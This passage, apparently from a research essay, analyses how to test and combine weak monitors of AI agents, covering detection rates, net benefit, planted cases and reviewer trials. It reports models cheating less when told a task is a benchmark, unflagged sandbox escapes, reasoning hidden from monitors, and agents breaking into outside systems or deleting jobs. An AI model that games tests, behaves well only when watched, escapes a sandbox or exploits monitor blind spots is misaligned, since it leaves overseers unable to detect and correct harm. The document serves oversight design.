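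One small experiment did measure a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

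For the newer model, an announced check would have found only about a fifth of the cheating. peralice calls this result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the chart covers a single environment. In the same post, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A developer who tested it only in the environments built to tempt it would have seen very little cheating.

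### What monitors still catch

The decline is uneven, and monitors still catch a lot. AISI tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with 32% for the newest model tested and under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, however, so unflagged escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor flagged nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

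Monitors that read both reasoning and actions do better. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra hidden mathematical side tasks that need written reasoning and found that such a monitor always detected them, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. That monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for anything harmful. Still, according to 凤凰网, even recent models struggle to leave something out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but that nothing suggests the trends will reverse by themselves.

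When a developer uses several monitors and the CoT monitor weakens, the others become more valuable. In the running example, if the CoT monitor's detection rate fell from 70% to 50%, and the monitors' misses were independent, the probe would add about 20 catches instead of 12. This might justify using a probe that was previously rejected for raising too many false alarms.

### When silence looks like safety

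Most of these changes reduce the number of real alarms, and so does an improvement in the agents' behaviour. The number of catches is a product of two things the developer can't see directly:

catches = harmful tasks × detection rate

Suppose the CoT monitor used to catch 70 harmful tasks in every 100,000 and now catches 10. At least two explanations fit:

| | Harmful tasks | Detection rate | Caught | Missed |
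|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave better | 14 | 70% | 10 | 4 |
| Monitor has lost its signal | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Reviewers would see the same 10 real cases in both situations. The number of false alarms may not help them tell the two apart, because a monitor can keep flagging harmless tasks at its usual rate after it has stopped recognising harmful ones.

Under the second explanation, a pass is also weaker evidence that a task is harmless. When both monitors worked, a task that neither of them flagged had about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being harmful. If the CoT monitor's detection rate has fallen to 10% and the probe's to 14%, that chance is about 1 in 1,240, not much lower than the 1 in 1,000 for a task picked at random. A developer who took the quiet months as proof of good behaviour and gave the agents more access would be relying on almost no evidence.

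### Feeding in known cases

Operators can tell the two explanations apart by regularly testing the monitor on planted harmful cases to measure its detection rate. If it still catches 70% of them, a fall in real catches probably means there is less harm of the kinds those cases represent.

AISI did a one-off version of this for a monitor that looked for cheating in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and treated the monitor's count as a lower bound. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company check whether its monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect an agent that went rogue.

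The number of cases matters. Suppose a developer feeds in 20 each month and investigates whenever the CoT monitor catches 10 or fewer:

| True detection rate | Chance of an investigation that month |
|---|---|
| 70% (unchanged) | 5% |
| 55% | 41% |
| 40% | 87% |

Monthly tests reveal a collapse in the monitor's catch rate almost at once, but may take a few months to reveal a gradual decline. If each month's test has only five cases and catching one or none triggers an investigation, a fall to a 40% catch rate would trigger one in only about a third of months. For the weak probe, which should catch about 8 of 20 cases, a suitable trigger is 4 or fewer catches. A healthy probe would score that low in 5% of months, and a probe whose direction has turned by 60° would do so in about 86%. It makes sense to run the cases after every model update as well, so that a stale probe doesn't go unnoticed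 until the next scheduled test.

Old and new test cases reveal different faults. If a developer replays the same recorded transcripts each month and a text monitor starts missing them, the fault is in the monitor or its threshold, because the text hasn't changed. For a probe, the developer has to run the transcripts through the current model to get fresh activations. The recordings can't show that the current model writes down less of its reasoning, because an older model wrote them. Detecting that change requires new cases produced by the current model, which bring back the problem of test awareness. If the model recognises the setup and behaves well, there is no harmful case for the monitor to catch, and the developer should exclude that run from the count instead of scoring the lack of an alert as correct.

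## Tests a monitor should pass before it is included

A developer can run eight tests before letting a weak monitor raise alarms. The monitor has to pass all eight, because a good result on one doesn't make up for failing another. For instance, a probe might find harm that the CoT monitor misses but distract reviewers so much that they stop less harm overall.

| Test | Measurement | Pass condition |
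|---|---|---|
| 1. It has a named target | Two people separately label sample cases from a written definition | They nearly always agree on which cases count |
| 2. It catches more harm | Run the pipeline with and without the monitor at the same alarm budget | The pipeline catches more harmful cases with it |
| 3. Its misses are different | Run it on harmful cases that the present monitors miss | It flags them clearly more often than it flags harmless cases |
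| 4. Its threshold is reliable | Set the threshold on independent harmless cases, then check it on new ones | At least 59 cases for a 5% budget or 299 for 1%, and the new cases stay within budget |
| 5. Its role is fixed in advance | Write down the combination rule and the grounds for overrides before testing | On planted cases, overrides don't make decisions worse than the rule's own |
| 6. It helps reviewers | Randomly vary whether reviewers see the signal | Reviewers who see it make better decisions |
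| 7. Other safeguards stay in place | Compare permissions, thresholds and manual checks before and after | Nobody has loosened any of them because of the monitor |
| 8. Its approval expires | Set a date for retesting and a rule for removal | The developer retests on time and removes the monitor if it fails |

The first four tests need only recorded and planted cases, so it makes sense to start with them. The reviewer trial takes the most work, and a monitor that catches nothing new doesn't need one.

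### A failure that people can recognise

A monitor for "misaligned behaviour" is hard to test because people will disagree about which transcripts count. A monitor for something narrower, such as the agent logging in with a password the user didn't give it, is easier to test because two people can label the transcripts the same way and a developer can plant examples.

Naming the target also shows what the pipeline doesn't cover. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted many computing jobs. A monitor flagged both, but the pipeline's second stage, which selects cases for researchers to read, didn't pass them on. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because that stage focuses on high-risk failures, though the company would have liked to see these cases too. A written list of targets for each stage could have shown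 beforehand that the second stage might not pass on cases of accidental damage.

Gao's proposed "contract" for a monitor specifies its target, when it reads its score, whether alarms count per request or per task, and which other monitor it must outperform. If a developer later changes any of these, the old test result no longer applies without a further argument that it carries over.

### Net benefit

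Comparing pipelines at the same alarm budget avoids the question of how many false alarms a catch is worth. A developer who is willing to pay for more reviews can't avoid it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for medical tests that puts catches and false alarms on one scale. The result is called net benefit:

net benefit = catches − false alarms / N

Here N is the number of false alarms worth one catch. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to calculating the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros, and has to convert one into the other before subtracting.

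They get N by asking how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. If the doctor would do at most 10, nine of those would be unnecessary, so N is 9. Suppose 10 men in a group of 100 have such a cancer, and a test finds 4 of them but wrongly flags 9 healthy men. Its net benefit is 4 − 9/9, or 3, which is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies.

In the running example, adding the probe under the "either" rule produces 12 more catches and 2,967 more false alarms, or about 247 false alarms per extra catch. The probe is worth adding only if the operator would accept more than that many false alarms to catch one more harmful task. An operator who would open at most 200 tasks to find a harmful one, for example, should reject it.

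This assumes that the two monitors miss harmful tasks independently. If their misses correlate at .5, the probe adds only about 0.8 of a catch per 100,000 tasks, and a catch has to be worth about 3,800 false alarms. Vickers and colleagues also compare every test with the simple alternatives of treating everyone and treating no one. For a developer, treating everyone means reviewing every task:

| False alarms worth one catch | CoT monitor alone | Either fires, independent misses | Either fires, misses correlated at .5 | Review every task |
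|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0 | 42.3 | 31.1 | −899.0 |
| 500 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 62.8 | −99.8 |
| 5,000 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 |

When misses are correlated, the probe is never the best option. Below about 3,300 false alarms per catch, the CoT monitor alone is best. Above that, reviewing everything is better, assuming reviewers recognise harm whenever they open a harmful task.

The same probe can also fail the test under one combination rule and pass easily under another, so the developer has to choose the rule before running the test. On the bell curves used earlier, a weighted sum of the two scores catches 83 harmful tasks while keeping the CoT monitor's original 999 false alarms, so it adds 13 to the net benefit whatever a catch is worth. A higher net benefit than the current pipeline isn't enough, because the developer might gain more by lowering the CoT monitor's threshold instead,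 as in the earlier comparison with the "either" rule.

Running a monitor uses resources even when it raises no alarm. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people a doctor would put through a perfect version of a test to find one case. Similarly, if an operator would run a perfect second language-model monitor on at most 50,000 tasks to find one harmful task, then a real monitor run on 100,000 tasks must catch at least two harmful tasks that the rest of the pipeline misses to be worth running, even if it raises no false alarms. For a probe, this minimum is close to zero because running one uses almost no extra resources.

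The developer should choose N, or a range of reasonable values, before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a value that lets a favoured monitor pass. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range.

They also argue that the better option doesn't have to win by a statistically significant margin. Someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be due to chance. This makes sense for a traveler who has to choose now, but a developer can usually keep the monitor switched off for reviewers while collecting more evidence, and so has more reason to wait when the results are uncertain.

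### Trials that vary what reviewers see

Net benefit counts alarms, but a reviewer can still let through a harmful task that raised one. Psychologists have a similar problem with tests that describe patients accurately without improving their treatment. Hayes, Nelson and Jarrett (1987) argued in *The Treatment Utility of Assessment* that an assessment must ultimately contribute to the outcome of treatment.

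In one of their designs, called manipulated assessment, researchers randomly divide patients into groups and vary which test results the clinicians see. Hunsley and Meyer explain that the same design can measure whether a test improves clinicians' decisions. They describe a 1981 study by Schwartz and Wiedel, in which six trainee doctors suggested diagnoses for 13 patients with possible neurological problems. The doctors always had the case history, physical examination and medical tests, and for half of the cases they also had the results of the MMPI personality questionnaire. Their diagnoses were significantly more accurate with the questionnaire results, though the study was very small.

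A developer can test monitors the same way. Each reviewer judges a random half of the transcripts with the probe's score and the other half without it. No reviewer sees the same transcript twice, but every transcript appears in both conditions across the group, so differences in reviewer skill or case difficulty can't favour either condition. The set has to include harmful tasks that the probe passes, because a reassuring score may mislead reviewers most on those tasks. The developer then compares how many harmful and harmless tasks reviewers stop with and without the score, and how long they take.

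The number of reviews needed depends on the size of the effect. In the Nottingham mammography pilot, the median reader's detection of cancers that the software missed fell from 71% to 39%. If reviews are independent, about 34 harmful reviews in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 290 in each. If only 1 in 15 tasks in the trial were harmful, as in the CoT monitor's real queue, the smaller drop would require about 8,700 reviews in total, or 1,450 hours at ten minutes each. Using a larger share of harmful tasks reduces the number of reviews needed, but reviewers miss a smaller share of harmful tasks when harm is common, so detection rates in both conditions will be higher than in practice.

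A small trial can rule out a large loss but not a modest one. The developer can keep gathering evidence after launch by hiding the probe's score on a random tenth of cases. Hunsley and Meyer note that this design, called manipulated assessment, also works as a time series on a single case, so a team with only one reviewer could show the score in some weeks and hide it in others.

If reviewers see only a combined score, the trial can compare a version of the score that includes the probe with one that doesn't. The developer can use the same transcripts to test the limits on overrides. If the rule's decisions have a higher net benefit than the decisions after reviewers' overrides, the developer should tighten the grounds for overriding the rule.

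### Credit, retesting and removal

Other safeguards should stay in place when a monitor is added, even though developers often want a monitor so that they can give agents more freedom. Any extra freedom should depend on what the monitor has been shown to add. If the two monitors' misses correlate at .5, the probe cuts unflagged harmful tasks only from 30 to about 29.2, and a rise of less than 3% in harmful tasks would cancel the gain. A developer who wants to remove a manual check or widen an agent's access should decide on and test that change separately.

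Retesting has to include the parts of the pipeline that change most often. Anthropic reports that it regularly updates its second-stage filters without evaluating how the updates affect the share of harmful cases the stage passes on. Those filters remove 95% of the flags they receive, so a small mistake in them could discard more harmful cases than a weak monitor adds.

It also helps to write the removal rule before the monitor goes live, because whoever switches off a running monitor may be blamed for the next incident, and keeping it carries no such risk. For example, an operator willing to accept up to 500 false alarms per new catch could remove the monitor if it exceeds that rate in two tests in a row. The developer can still record its scores and bring it back if harm becomes more common.

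### Logging, audits and investigations

A monitor that isn't good enough to raise alarms can still be useful. The least disruptive option is to record its scores without showing them to anyone, which lets the developer measure its false alarms on real traffic and compare it with the other monitors when a harmful case turns up. In Gao's tests on a small model, extracting the activations added no measurable delay to single requests and less than 0.1% to batches of eight. A score takes almost no storage, but the activations took 4 to 41 MiB. The developer can often keep just the transcript and run it through the same model again later.

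Logging does nothing to stop harm in the meantime. The developer can get more out of the signal by using it to choose cases for audit, meaning an occasional careful check of tasks that raised no alarm. Suppose the developer can audit 500 of the tasks that the CoT monitor passed:

| How the developer chooses the 500 tasks | Harmful tasks found on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.15 |
| From the probe's alarms, independent misses | 2.0 |
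| From the probe's alarms, misses correlated at .5 | 0.13 |

If the two monitors' misses are independent, using the probe to choose audit cases makes the audit about 13 times as productive, but if the misses are strongly correlated, the probe does no better than chance. Audits can wait until reviewers have time, so they don't delay responses to live alarms. The developer should also choose some audit cases at random, because the probe can't reveal harm that both monitors miss.

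A signal can also be valuable after an incident even if it is useless for live alarms. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further cases in about 481 million stored transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

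The first scan would have been unusable as a live alarm because it produced about 2.3 million flags for each incident. The company used it as a filter instead, already knowing what kind of failure it was looking for, and the scan cut the amount of reading by 98%.

Investigations like this require records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring covered the incident. In another case, a setting switched off biological-misuse classifiers for outside data workers for eleven months, along with the logging of the classifiers' flags, so nobody saw what they would have caught. Anthropic still had stored transcripts, which it reviewed without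 finding evidence of concerning misuse. Alarms and logs should therefore have separate switches.

### When real harm is too rare to count

Developers can run these tests even if they never see enough real harm to test on. They can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, so they need to plant only the harmful cases, and a fairly small number can be informative.

Suppose a developer plants 100 harmful tasks and the CoT monitor misses 30. If the probe catches none of those 30, it probably catches fewer than 10% of such misses in general, and the developer can reject it with some confidence. If it catches 12, the 95% interval for its new catches runs from about 7 to 18 per 100 harmful tasks, so each new catch could come with anywhere from about 170 to 440 false alarms. An operator who would accept up to 1,000 false alarms per new catch can decide from this result, but one who would accept only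 250 can't yet tell whether the probe is worth adding.

A more serious problem is that planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's current monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour in one test set, but only 5 of 7 real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk. Seven cases are too few to establish a difference, but the two misses are a good reason to keep every real incident as a test case. Planted transcripts should also be as long as real ones, because the same monitor caught fewer cases on a hard benchmark when a long stretch of harmless text preceded them.

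If nobody can build convincing examples of a failure, the developer can't show that a monitor detects it. Until some appear, logging is a better choice than live alarms.

### When the stakes are catastrophic

If a missed case could cause a catastrophe, any extra catch may seem to justify any number of false alarms. Classical decision theory partly supports this. Vickers and colleagues accept that, in theory, any improvement in net benefit is worth having, and when N is very large, each false alarm barely reduces net benefit.

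But high stakes don't favour the weak monitor in particular. If the developer will accept more than about 5,300 false alarms per catch, reviewing every task beats the "either" rule, even when the monitors' misses are independent. If there aren't enough reviewers to do that, each new alarm displaces another from review, and the developer has to compare pipelines at the same alarm budget. If the longer queue also makes reviewers less attentive, the pipeline may stop less harm than before. Adding the monitor then does more damage as the stakes rise, because each lost catch matters more.

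A better response to high stakes is to value different failures separately. Suppose 1 of the 100 harmful tasks is catastrophic and catching it justifies 10,000 false alarms, while catching each of the other 99 justifies 50. If the probe is no better at catching the catastrophic task than the others, its 12 new catches justify about 1,800 false alarms on average, fewer than the 2,967 it adds. If the catastrophic task is always among those 12, they justify 10,550. The developer should therefore test the probe on planted examples of the catastrophic failure, and could use a low threshold for that failure alone.

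### Monitors as a deterrent

A monitor could also prevent harm it would never have caught, if agents or their users behave better when they know the monitor is there. Tests that measure what a monitor catches would not show this benefit.

A little evidence suggests that models respond to cues of this kind. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the task included a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. But a benchmark isn't a monitor, and a model that behaves well only when it expects a check may shift its misbehaviour to times when it doesn't. To test for deterrence, a developer could randomly vary whether it tells agents about the monitor, then measure harm with a separate check that the agents don't know about.

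Even if deterrence works, the monitor doesn't need to send alarms to reviewers. The developer can tell agents that a monitor records their activity and send its scores only to a log, which would provide the deterrent without the 2,967 false alarms.

### How developers justify their monitors

Developers mostly defend their sets of monitors by how much activity the monitors cover and how well each one performs alone. OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth, with complementary layers that include safety training, behavioural tests, code review by agents and chain-of-thought monitoring.

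OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This supports the design of OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents, which reads both the agents' tool use and their reasoning after each session, then sends suspicious cases to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). The comparison doesn't show how much that monitor adds to the company's other layers of oversight.

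Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes two monitors, each with a clear role. The first reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent systems. The second also reads the prompts. It checks everything the first one flags, plus 25% of important tool use in those systems, 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic.

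Checking more traffic can help more than adding another monitor. If a developer samples 0.2% of traffic, a monitor that detects 90% of the harmful exchanges it checks has about a 1 in 550 chance of flagging any given one. Adding a second monitor to the same sample can't raise that chance above 1 in 500, but using the first monitor to check ten times as much traffic would raise it to about 1 in 55.

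The report tests each monitor separately. The first monitor flagged between 72% and 97% of cases in three sets of planted or simulated misbehaviour, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. The report doesn't give the number of harmful cases that each monitor catches and the other misses.

Anthropic compared two versions of the second monitor, the newer of which reasoned before giving its verdict. In one set of 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task, the old version detected 70% and the new one 93%. But the new version also flagged more ordinary traffic, 1% instead of 0.3%. Under the bell curves used earlier, the old version would have caught about 83% of the runs if Anthropic had lowered its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary traffic. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from raising more alarms.

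Anthropic also added five harmful transcripts to a day's traffic to test the stage that decides what researchers see. Four reached the researchers. With so few cases, the true share of harmful transcripts that would reach them could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

The report includes some evidence that one safeguard catches what another misses. Anthropic trained a model to misbehave in certain situations, and its pre-release audit missed the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. In real use, monitoring also found several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected. Monitoring added detections in both settings, but these individual cases don't establish a rate.

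Incidents are another reason to add monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to its containment and monitoring after the unauthorised access in its cybersecurity tests. An incident shows what a new monitor should catch, but not how much it would add to the existing ones.

Outside reviewers can't supply that measure without access to the monitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the August report from the document alone. A developer could give reviewers most of what they need by running every monitor on the same planted cases and reporting, in one small table, how many each monitor caught alone, how many they caught together, and how many they all missed.
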